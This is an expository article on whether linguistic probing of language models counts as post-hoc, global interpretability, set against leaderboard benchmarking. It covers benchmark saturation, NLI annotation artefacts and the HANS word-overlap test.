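# Linguistic probing of language models as post-hoc interpretability, compared with leaderboard benchmarking

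## What a language model, a linguistic probe and a leaderboard are

Linguistic probing tests a trained language model for specific linguistic knowledge, such as whether its verbs agree with their subjects or how it handles negation. The test sentences and categories come from linguistic theory. Most people who compare language models instead use a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their scores on shared tests. In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Toronto, Li (2022) starts by asking what a linguist's test adds if researchers and users can already see from a leaderboard which model is best.

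### Probabilities and hidden states

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it returns the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. In an illustration in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The items in the vocabulary are called tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but longer or rarer words consist of several tokens. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", as Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

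The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication:

p(The car is yellow) = p(The) × p(car | The) × p(is | The car) × p(yellow | The car is)

The bar means "given". Researchers often work with the negative logarithm of each factor, which they call surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

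A model gets its probabilities from training. At first its predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the model's guess with the word that came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its calculations) to reduce the error. Nobody writes grammar rules into the model, so it is an open question what grammar the finished model has.

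The layers of a language model lie between the input and the probabilities. Each layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, for every token and computes a new one, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, write a layer's hidden states as a matrix with one row per token. A last calculation turns the final layer's matrix into probabilities over the vocabulary. Even a small model produces many numbers. Google's original BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token in each layer, so a six-token sentence produces 12 × 6 × 768 = 55,296 numbers, none of them labelled. Hidden states also depend on context, so "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb get different ones, whereas older methods gave each word a single fixed vector.

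Language models differ in which tokens they use to make a prediction. Left-to-right models, also known as causal or autoregressive models, predict each token only from the tokens before it. To write text, such a model picks a token from its predicted distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. GPT, Claude and Llama work like this. Their developers turn them into chat models partly by instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Some current models work differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) mentions diffusion models, which fill in many tokens in parallel and are now in production use.

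Masked models, of which BERT is the best known, learn to fill in blanks. BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens in a text and hides most of these, and the model has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence beginning "The ___ of Walden Pond is so beautifully". RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers used more data and dropped one of BERT's training tasks. People generally use masked models to produce vectors for some other purpose, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, rather than to write running text. Much of the probing literature concerns BERT and its relatives, while the products now in use are mostly left-to-right. The difference also affects the tests, because a masked model can use the end of "The boy ___ music" when it chooses between "likes" and "like", while a left-to-right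 model has only "The boy" to go on.

A model is frozen when its parameters stay fixed while someone studies it. Fine-tuning changes the parameters. For example, people usually use BERT by adding a small output layer and training both on labelled examples of a task. Prompting a chat model does not change its parameters, even if the prompt contains worked examples. Freezing matters in probing because a model that kept learning during the test might gain knowledge from the test itself.

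### Grammar, meaning and the ground between them

Syntax is the study of how words combine into well-formed phrases and sentences, and semantics is the study of what those combinations mean. "The car are yellow" is syntactically wrong because a singular subject needs a singular verb, as in "The car is yellow." A sentence can also be grammatical but meaningless. Noam Chomsky's classic example, from 1957, is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." The same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless," are both meaningless and ungrammatical.

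Many phenomena involve both syntax and semantics, and linguists speak of the syntax-semantics interface. In "Carlos said that Lori helped him", "him" can refer to Carlos. "Himself" would not work there, because a reflexive pronoun must refer to someone in its own clause, and the only candidate is Lori. Getting this right requires knowing both the structure of the sentence and who each word refers to. Negation, quantifiers such as "at most six", and control (who is to leave in "Ann promised Bob to leave") raise similar problems.

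A language model's probabilities do not directly measure grammaticality. Li points out that a grammatical sentence full of rare words, "Those narwhals come from Tuktoyaktuk", can be less probable than the ungrammatical "The car are yellow". Length, plausibility and world knowledge also affect a sentence's probability, as Li and Kim (2026) explain in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. The probability of a single sentence is therefore poor evidence about grammar, and the usual remedy is to compare two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested.

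### Two kinds of probe

A behavioural probe uses only a model's outputs or output probabilities on carefully built sentences. For the car example, a researcher gives a left-to-right model the words "The car" and records the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. If these are 0.20 and 0.01, the surprisals are about 2.3 and 6.6 bits. The model passes the item because the correct verb has the lower surprisal.

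One such pass proves very little, since "car is" may be a common pair of words. So the researcher builds many items, including some difficult ones. In "The car behind those trees is yellow", a plural noun comes right before the verb, so a model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would choose "are". Most of the skill in behavioural probing lies in ruling out shortcuts like this one. Li considers the approach likely to outlast changes in model design, because it assumes nothing about a model's internal workings. However, if a company does not release its model's probabilities, a researcher can only work from the text the model produces.

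Researchers use a representational probe to test whether a model's hidden states contain linguistic information. The standard example is part of speech. A researcher runs sentences through a frozen model and saves each word's hidden state at one layer, including "work" in "They work late" and "work" in "Their work is late". A probing classifier, a small and often linear model, then learns to predict "verb" for the first vector and "noun" for the second. If it also succeeds on examples outside its training data, that layer probably contains part-of-speech information, provided that suitable controls rule out that the classifier learned the task without relying on such information in the hidden states.

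A probe's success shows that the information is recoverable, but not whether the model uses it to choose its next token. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count this among the basic limits of probing classifiers. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need a different kind of experiment, in which they change the hidden states and observe the effect on the output.

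Li and Kim used both kinds of probe on 25 publicly available models, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They first established, behaviourally, that every model beat chance at giving grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical counterparts. Then they turned to the hidden states in the final layer, in most cases at the full stop or question mark that closes the sentence. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be:

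1. Subtract the overall average from all the vectors, so that they are centred on zero.
2. Average the vectors of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀).
3. Take the difference, θ = μ₁ − μ₀, which is a direction in the space of hidden states.
4. Classify a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if the product θᵀx is above zero.

This rule separated good sentences from bad ones in a wide range of the models. A direction that Li and Kim computed from one grammatical phenomenon also worked on many others and, to some degree, in other languages. They found that other sentence properties, such as plausibility, could not fully account for the result. This is fairly strong evidence against the suspicion that models track only how likely a sentence is. However, it shows only that the information can be recovered from the models, and the direction might have little effect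 on the text the models produce.

The terms "behavioural" and "representational" are Li's, and other authors use different ones. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) call every probe of hidden states a "structural probe", including the part-of-speech classifier. A conference tutorial, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (2020), similarly puts probing classifiers under "structural analyses". In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) use "probing" only for work on hidden states and put behavioural tests in a separate category. "Structural probe" is also the name of a specific method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It recovers a sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, from the distances between hidden states. From here on, "structural probe" means only Hewitt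 and Manning's method, and "linguistic probing" covers both behavioural and representational probes.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Building one requires turning an abstract ability into concrete questions and a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for large language models to assess how well this is done. Its central term is construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability being tested. A high score on a valid test of "intelligence" would mean that the model is in some sense intelligent. If the test has low validity, the same score may be irrelevant or misleading.

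A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. When BERT was new, prominent leaderboards included SQuAD 2, for question answering, and SuperGLUE, for a set of language-understanding tasks. Leaderboards often listed a human score for comparison. Researchers can use a leaderboard to see whether a new model beats the old ones, and a company can use it to pick a model for its product, perhaps after also considering cost and speed.

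Current leaderboards tend to combine more tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, published the weights for the ten scores in version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index. GDPval-AA v2, which tests models on long tasks as agents, counted for 20%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 for 16%, a banking simulation for 14% and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, for 12%. The other six counted for between 4% and 8% each. None of the ten is a test of grammar. Version 5 has since replaced this version, but a weighted index still works the same way. With the June weights, a model that gained 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam and lost 20 on GPQA, a science test with a weight of 6%, would have the same total as before, so anyone who saw only the total would miss both changes.

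Entries with different ranks can also have similar scores. In one ranking on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page in late 2026, the tenth and thirteenth entries are 12 points apart, with error margins of 24 and 18 points.

A probe and a benchmark can cover the same subject matter, since anyone can add up a model's results on a linguist's test sentences and put the totals in a table. The two must therefore differ in what people want the results for. Describing that difference requires some vocabulary from interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain models in terms that people can understand.

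### Kinds of explanation

Some models are interpretable by design, which is usually called intrinsic interpretability. A small decision tree is an example, since anyone can follow its branches. For larger systems, Gao and colleagues' test is whether the interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its answer on those concepts alone. It may therefore lose relevant information that the chosen concepts don't cover.

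Post-hoc interpretability explains existing models that were not designed to be explainable, such as BERT and GPT. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most explanation techniques for large language models as post-hoc. Madsen and colleagues see practical advantages in these methods, which cannot make a model perform worse and which investigators can apply after a model has caused harm, when somebody has to account for what happened. Their survey also reports the main complaint, that post-hoc explanations can be false. An explanation that comes from outside the model's computation may not match it. Intrinsic designs are not entirely free of this concern, because the claim that a model is interpretable by design also needs checking.

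The other distinction is between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers a single prediction. In one of Madsen and colleagues' running examples, a classifier gives a probability of 0.91 to the correct label, "positive", for the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". A local explanation might identify "best" as the word that contributed most to that result. A global explanation summarises the whole model, but only in a particular respect, and it need not be complete. Madsen and colleagues remark that printing all of a model's weights would technically be a global explanation, although it would be extremely hard to read.

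A model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement, measured over thousands of sentences and broken down by sentence type, is global in this sense. It shows how the model generally handles agreement and where it tends to fail, but not why the model wrote "are" in one particular sentence. Li claims that linguistic probing as a whole is a post-hoc and global form of interpretability, and that it therefore serves a different need from a leaderboard.

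## The argument that linguistic probing is post-hoc interpretability

Li reaches this claim by way of a complaint about benchmarks. Leaderboards already let researchers compare models and let companies choose between them, so anyone who proposes another kind of test needs to explain what the scores leave out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Benchmarks saturate, even when nobody thinks that models have mastered the underlying task.
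2. This can happen because models find shortcuts in the data.
3. Linguistic theory helps researchers to build tests on which the shortcuts fail.
4. Researchers use these tests to understand models that are already in wide use. Building a new model that scores well on them matters less.
5. Linguistic probing is therefore a form of post-hoc interpretability, and it gives a global view of a model by showing where the model is weak.

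Most of this argument is sound, but saturation matters less to it than shortcuts do, and the last step follows only with an extra assumption about how researchers report their results.

### Saturation

Models beat the human scores on SQuAD 2 and SuperGLUE within months of each benchmark's release, although the designers meant both to be difficult. Li draws here on Bowman and Dahl (2021), who argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that evaluation is broken for many language tasks. The best systems had already approached or passed human performance on all nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), SuperGLUE's predecessor. When the SuperGLUE team asked other researchers for harder tasks in 2019, it had to keep most of the submissions off the leaderboard because BERT already matched a majority vote of crowdworkers (paid annotators without special training) on them.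 By 2021, newer models had effectively saturated the eight tasks that were hard enough for BERT.

A model can beat the human score without understanding language better than people do. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. A human annotator answers such a question with a personal judgement, whereas a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn which answer annotators usually give and so outscore any single annotator.

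Saturation also makes progress harder to detect. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of a model's errors, just as an improvement from 80% to 81% does. But Bowman and Dahl estimate that a benchmark needs about a hundred times as many items to detect the smaller improvement reliably.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) is a systematic study of the problem. It treats a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a ceiling. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the index that goes with this definition:

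S = exp(−R²), where R = Δ / SE(Δ)

Δ is the gap between the scores of the top models, in practice the top five, and SE(Δ) is the standard error of that gap. S is about 0.02 (low saturation) when the gap is twice its standard error, about 0.37 (moderate) when the two are equal, and about 0.89 (high) when the gap is a third of its standard error. The index depends only on how well the benchmark separates the top models, so it doesn't show why their scores are so close.

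Models' scores sometimes bunch together because the models have become good at the task. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI reported in its 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on it, and called the benchmark saturated. There is little reason to suspect a shortcut, since the model had already helped to solve open problems in mathematics. Scores bunch near zero on a harder set from Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, so the set cannot yet rank those four.

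The case for linguistic tests thus rests on the complaint that models can get high benchmark scores for the wrong reasons. Saturation alone is a reason to write a harder benchmark, which mathematicians can do without linguists.

### Shortcuts and controlled contrasts

The example in the thesis comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). To build large datasets, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write hypotheses of each kind.

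Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in habitual patterns, which they call annotation artefacts. For example, one premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, a crowdworker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", since adding a negation is an easy way to contradict something. For the neutral hypothesis, the crowdworker added a purpose, writing that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. To measure these artefacts, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It performed well, even though properly judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both.

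In the data used in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis containing the words "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". Phrases such as "a human" or "is outside" strongly predicted entailment, because crowdworkers often wrote entailed sentences by making the premise more general.

Training barely penalizes a model for learning the negation habit. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a version of MultiNLI, another inference dataset, with 206,175 training examples. Only 1,521, under 1%, are entailments with a negation word. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, where the habit gives the wrong answer. If the test data come from the same crowdworkers as the training data, the problem barely lowers the average score.

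Someone who knows how negation works can write sentences in which a negation word does not predict the label. In the following illustration, the shortcut is to answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis has a negation word and "entailment" otherwise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students left early. | No student left early. | contradiction | contradiction |
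| Nobody left early. | No student left early. | entailment | contradiction |
| Two students left early. | At least one student left early. | entailment | entailment |
| Nobody left early. | Two students left early. | contradiction | entailment |

A model that relies on the shortcut gets half of these right, which is no better than guessing between the two labels, however well it does on MultiNLI.

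Kharitonov and Chaabouni showed the same thing in a toy experiment with letters, which Baroni (2021) describes in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*. They trained neural networks on four examples: aabaa → b, bbabb → a, aaaaa → a and bbbbb → b. A network could get all of these right by copying either the middle letter or the third letter, and the two rules give the same answer on every five-letter string. On the seven-letter string aaabaaa, however, the middle letter is b and the third is a. Of the four kinds of network they tried, two strongly preferred the middle letter and two the third. Models with identical scores can therefore have learned different rules, and only a test item on which those rules give different answers can show which.

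Li thinks that benchmark designers will struggle to remove such artefacts, because natural text and crowdworkers both introduce biases. Most language tasks also lack a precise account of how the right answer depends on the input. Linguists have such accounts for many phenomena, after decades of studying which sentences are grammatical and how their form relates to their meaning. A researcher can use this work by writing templates that generate sentences with a given structure, or by borrowing carefully controlled sentences that psycholinguists wrote for experiments on people.

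The thesis's claim that this knowledge lets researchers "eliminate shortcut heuristics" is too strong, though. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Kodner, Payne and Heinz point out that a model could pass every subject-verb agreement item in BLiMP, a popular set of minimal pairs, by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun. That rule fails on sentences such as "Behind those trees the car is safe", but researchers will only detect the shortcut if they think to include such a sentence. Linguistic theory helps them anticipate shortcuts and find them in other people's tests, but it cannot guarantee that none are left.

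### Where probes fit among explanations

Even if a researcher has a good set of controlled items, it is not obvious why testing a model on them should count as interpretability. Leaderboards also score trained models, so testing a model after training is not enough to make the test post-hoc interpretability.

Li takes the category from the survey by Madsen and colleagues, who arrange explanation methods in a table. The columns show how much information about the model a method needs, from black-box methods, which only require running the model, to methods that require all its weights and operations. The rows show what kind of explanation a method gives, in rough order of abstraction. A small group between the local and global explanations explains one output class, for example how a language model's choice of "she" depends on whether the sentence is about a nurse.

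"Linguistic information" is one of four kinds of global explanation in the table. The others cover how the model relates words to each other, which examples are representative of its behaviour, and which simple rules summarise part of it. In the "linguistic information" row, behavioural probes are in the black-box column. Representational probes are in a later column because they need access to the model's internals.

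A global explanation need only cover one aspect of a model, so a report on negation can be global without covering agreement, arithmetic or anything else. Madsen and colleagues do not consider this a defect. They cite Tim Miller, an AI researcher who draws on the social sciences to argue that an effective explanation must select one or two causes from very many. The "global view" in Li's argument is limited in the same way, because it covers a model's general behaviour only on the phenomena that somebody has written items for.

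The survey also has a criterion for when a behavioural test counts as an explanation, and the inference marked by "therefore" depends on it. Madsen and colleagues warn that performance on a challenge dataset (a set of deliberately difficult items) does not necessarily provide interpretability. Their example is HANS, a 2019 test for word-overlap shortcuts in inference models. They say that if its creators had published only an average, HANS would have been a measure of robustness. It provides interpretability because each item is labelled with the pattern it follows, so readers can see where a model fails.

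Suppose two models are tested on 400 items, with 100 each on agreement, reflexives, quantifiers and negation. One model scores 80% in every category. The other scores 100% on the first three and 20% on negation. Both average 80%, so they would tie on a leaderboard, but a hospital that wants to process notes such as "no sign of infection" should avoid the second.

By this criterion, the same sentences can serve as a benchmark or as an explanation, depending on what people publish and what they want to know. *GLUE* did both in 2018. It ranked models by their average task score and, outside the ranking, published results on a separate diagnostic set, with each item tagged for the linguistic phenomenon it demonstrates. According to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), the set has 1,104 sentence pairs in four broad categories: lexical semantics, predicate-argument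 structure, logic, and knowledge and common sense. GLUE's designers picked the items by hand and did not expect the results to reflect a model's overall performance.

Bowman and Dahl give a reason to keep linguistic probing separate from benchmarking. They agree that expert-written items help diagnose specific failures but consider them "counterproductive" in a broad benchmark. Experts tend to write about phenomena their field already studies, so the benchmark would overrepresent these and miss others. Researchers would also have direct control over the data used to judge their own systems. Bowman and Dahl would rather repair benchmarks directly, with test data that cover the full range of language in the relevant domain, reliable labels, enough items to detect real differences, and some penalty for harmful social biases.

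This fits Li's concession that probing is not meant to replace benchmarking, since the two meet different needs. A set of negation items is a poor basis for choosing a general-purpose model because it leaves out almost everything the model will have to do. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, likewise count linguistic diagnostics as a part of evaluation that helps developers find specific things to improve and need not produce an overall ranking.

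There is also a historical reason why building a top-scoring model matters less in probing. Researchers have tried to improve neural models by giving them explicit linguistic knowledge, with little gain in performance. Li's explanation is that ordinary training already teaches models much of this structure implicitly, so the extra help is redundant. Linguists have contributed more by testing models. Also, if developers competed on a particular set of negation items, they could train on similar sentences, and a high score would again be hard to interpret.

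### Whether a breakdown explains anything

A table of scores by phenomenon may show that a model fails on negation without showing why. Such a table may count as interpretability under one of the two definitions quoted in the survey by Madsen and colleagues, but not under the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms that a human can understand, which a breakdown into "negation" and "agreement" arguably satisfies. Miller defines it as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", and the table does not meet that standard.

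A well-designed breakdown narrows down the causes. If a model gets the first and third rows of the negation table right and the other two wrong, over hundreds of similar items, the shortcut is a much better explanation than a general weakness at inference. This still explains only the model's behaviour, by describing the rule its answers follow. A developer needs other methods to find out which part of the network or which training examples are responsible.

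More than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Kodner and colleagues borrow the example of two clocks that look alike from the outside, although one is digital and the other analogue. They conclude that, in research on cognition, a model's failures are more informative than its successes. Something similar seems true of linguistic probing. A model may pass an agreement test because it has learned agreement or because of a shortcut that nobody noticed. If it fails on clear sentences in a fair format, it has a weakness that its users need to know about, whatever the mechanism. This suits a method whose stated purpose is to find weaknesses, but it also means that a report that finds none deserves less trust than one that finds some.

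Madsen and colleagues distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model, and its usefulness to people. They think faithfulness is generally not a concern for behavioural probes, because the results are the model's behaviour. It is a serious concern for representational probes, because researchers have trained probing classifiers to high accuracy on the hidden states of untrained models, and on labels assigned to words at random.

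Researchers have given less attention to whether either kind of probe is useful. The HANS study recruited people only to check the dataset, and nobody tested whether the breakdown helped anyone understand a model. Madsen and colleagues found it worrying that so few studies in this large literature tested whether their explanations were useful.

Researchers have run such tests for other methods. SP-LIME picks out a few predictions that together show which words matter most to a classifier. In one experiment, people had to choose the better of two classifiers, one of which had been trained on biased data. Of those who saw SP-LIME's examples, 89% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who saw a random selection. It would be simple to run a similar experiment for linguistic probing, testing whether people who have seen a model's scores by phenomenon predict its answers to new sentences better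 than people who have seen only the average. Without such results, the claim that a breakdown makes a model easier to understand rests mostly on plausibility.

### Models designed to be interpretable

Some researchers reject post-hoc methods altogether. Andreas Madsen, the first author of the 2021 survey, co-wrote *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 report from the company Guide Labs. The report argues that the problem begins in training, because a standard model learns to predict text and nothing in that process encourages it to organise its computation into parts that people can understand. Researchers who use post-hoc methods are then looking for parts that may never have formed.

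The report sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must correctly predict what happens when somebody intervenes on the model (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention (validity). A probing classifier fails on agreement because it may find information that does not affect the output. Methods that blank out a word and measure the effect often fail on validity because the model was not trained on text with such gaps.

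Guide Labs' alternative is Steerling-8B, a model that computes its output through a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This weakens the old argument that post-hoc methods are needed because interpretable models must perform much worse.

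However, this objection to Li applies mainly to representational probes. A behavioural probe involves no claim about the model's internal variables. The researcher reports only that the model gave certain answers to certain sentences, and no property of the training process could make that report unfaithful. The sentences may be unusual, but the researcher wants to know what the model does with them.

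Linguistic tests would still be needed even if a model were interpretable by design. The guarantee in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* covers only particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and not whether people can understand the whole model. A user who knows that the concept "medicine" contributed to a sentence still doesn't know whether the model reliably distinguishes "no sign of infection" from "signs of infection". Many people also use models without such a design.

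According to the report, models that perform equally well can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms, and explanations of one may contradict explanations of another. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's letter-copying networks are a small example. This should worry behavioural researchers too, because a breakdown of one model's errors cannot replace a test of its successor, even if the two have the same leaderboard score. Researchers have to repeat their probes for every model they care about.

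### Working without a shared score

Leaderboards also help a field reject bad ideas. If a researcher's clever idea for improving a translation system doesn't work, the score will usually show it. Interpretability has no equivalent score. Several of its methods attracted great enthusiasm, then lost much of their credibility when follow-up studies found that the results were fragile or applied only to selected cases. A well-known exercise in neuroscience shows how easily standard methods can mislead. Researchers applied the field's usual tools to a simple microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely, and got plausible results that missed how the chip works.

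Bowman and Dahl have a similar worry about language research. They argue that without a metric everyone trusts, newcomers hesitate to contribute, and specialists are free to choose evaluation settings that hide a lack of progress. A linguist who writes a new set of items for each paper has a lot of this freedom.

Linguistic probing is easier to check than most interpretability work because part of it has right answers. Whether "The car are yellow" is acceptable English does not depend on any theory about neural networks, and another researcher can run the same items on the same model and check the scores. But there is no answer key for inferring from a 95% score on these items that the model has learned subject-verb agreement. That inference can be wrong, since a model could score well by following the leftmost-noun rule instead.

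One remedy is to test a method on models whose workings the researcher already knows. But nobody can be sure which algorithm a realistically trained model has learned, and forcing a particular algorithm on a model may make it unlike those in use. So probing researchers have to provide much of the rigor themselves, by naming the shortcuts they have ruled out and publishing their test items for others to challenge.

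### Disagreements among linguists

Li's argument relies on linguistic theory for its test items and categories, but linguists disagree about what this research has to do with their subject. Baroni noticed in 2021 that linguists mostly ignored it. Of the 514 citations of a well-known 2016 paper by Tal Linzen and colleagues on agreement in neural networks, only six came from theoretical linguistics, and three of those were opinion pieces. Baroni also found no reference to deep learning in the bibliographies of 37 recent papers from LingBuzz, an online linguistics archive.

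Baroni argued that researchers had misunderstood what their results meant for linguistics. They tended to treat neural networks as blank slates, so that a network's success with grammar would count against the view that humans are born with grammatical knowledge. The letter-copying experiment undermines that assumption, because different networks showed different biases on the same four examples. Baroni proposed treating networks as linguistic theories that predict which sentences people will accept.

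He complained that researchers were far too casual, for that purpose, about which networks they studied. At a 2018 workshop on analysing neural networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers examined LSTMs, an older kind of network. Two years later all nine examined Transformers, the design behind BERT and GPT, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Researchers had followed whatever worked best in applications. The criticism is fair if the aim is a theory of human language, but if the aim is to understand the models that people use, as Li says, researchers are right to follow the applications.

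Kodner and colleagues reject the idea that a language model could be a theory of language. They argue that a theory has to explain, and that these models only predict. They also point out that nobody can judge whether a model matches human abilities without a separate account of those abilities. This second point is close to Li's reason for bringing in linguistics, although Kodner and colleagues mean generative linguistics in particular, the tradition Chomsky founded.

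In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to 25 commentators on their earlier article urging linguists to take language models seriously. One group of critics calls the models "useless for linguistics", on the grounds that they are probabilistic systems trained on strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can learn from strings and still represent hierarchical structure, and that experiments have found such structure in current models. But they deny that models replace linguistic theory. They write that anyone who wants to explain how a model handles language will have to use the constructs of linguistics "or else reinvent them".

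None of this seriously weakens the claim that probing is post-hoc interpretability. Li accepts that probing experiments do not show how humans process language, but the argument does not depend on their showing this. People who disagree about how much models reveal about the human mind can still agree that a particular model fails on negation.

The choice of theory makes a bigger difference, because it affects how researchers group the failures. Most linguists would agree that "The car are yellow" is wrong, whatever their theory, but they would not all describe a model's trouble with "Bob cut Joe the bread" the same way. In construction grammar, which Li adopts for one set of experiments, the sentence pattern itself carries the meaning that Joe receives the bread, so the model lacks knowledge of a construction. In lexicalist theories, that meaning comes from the verb, so the same errors would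 show a lack of knowledge about verbs. If researchers publish the result for each item along with the category scores, other linguists can regroup the items.

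## HANS: a high benchmark score that hid a word-overlap shortcut

Madsen and colleagues used HANS as their example of a test that explains something only because its results are broken down. HANS, which appeared in 2019, tests models trained on MultiNLI (MNLI), then among the most popular benchmarks for language models.

### Natural language inference and MNLI

Benchmark designers liked natural language inference because the output is simple. The model labels each pair of sentences "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", but the right label can depend on quantifiers, tense, belief or what a pronoun refers to.

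*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI as a harder successor to SNLI, on which the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy. SNLI's premises were all image captions, while MNLI's come from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. Crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, producing about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training.

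Four more people then labelled each test pair, and the majority label became the official answer. Individual labels matched it 88.7% of the time. Some pairs are debatable. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the official answer is "neutral", but one of the four annotators chose "entailment".

Five of the ten genres appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can test models on unfamiliar kinds of text. The best of the three models that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on familiar genres and 72.1% on new ones. The change of genre evidently made little difference, perhaps because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses the same way for all ten.

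### Three suspected heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting many MNLI pairs right by checking whether the hypothesis reused material from the premise. They described three versions of this shortcut:

| Heuristic | What the model assumes a premise entails | Example where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
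| Subsequence | Any unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

The heuristics are nested. For example, "The artist slept" is a complete clause in its premise, so it is also an unbroken string of words from the premise, and all its words appear there.

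Learning these rules helps a model fit MNLI. In the training data, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so the heuristic is right on 89% of the pairs it applies to. For the constituent heuristic, the counts are 1,004 and 58, or 95%. A model that got all 261 pairs contradicting the lexical overlap heuristic wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. Even those pairs may not teach it much, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while still using the first.

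### How the test sentences were built

The HANS team wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One of the templates for the subsequence heuristic is:

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the correct answer is "non-entailment". The team generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, 30,000 in all.

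They also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. Otherwise, a model might correctly reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read. One pair has the premise "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" and the hypothesis "The doctor believed the lawyer". This pair would be unfair to a model that had only seen "believed" followed by a person, so they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in every construction the templates need.

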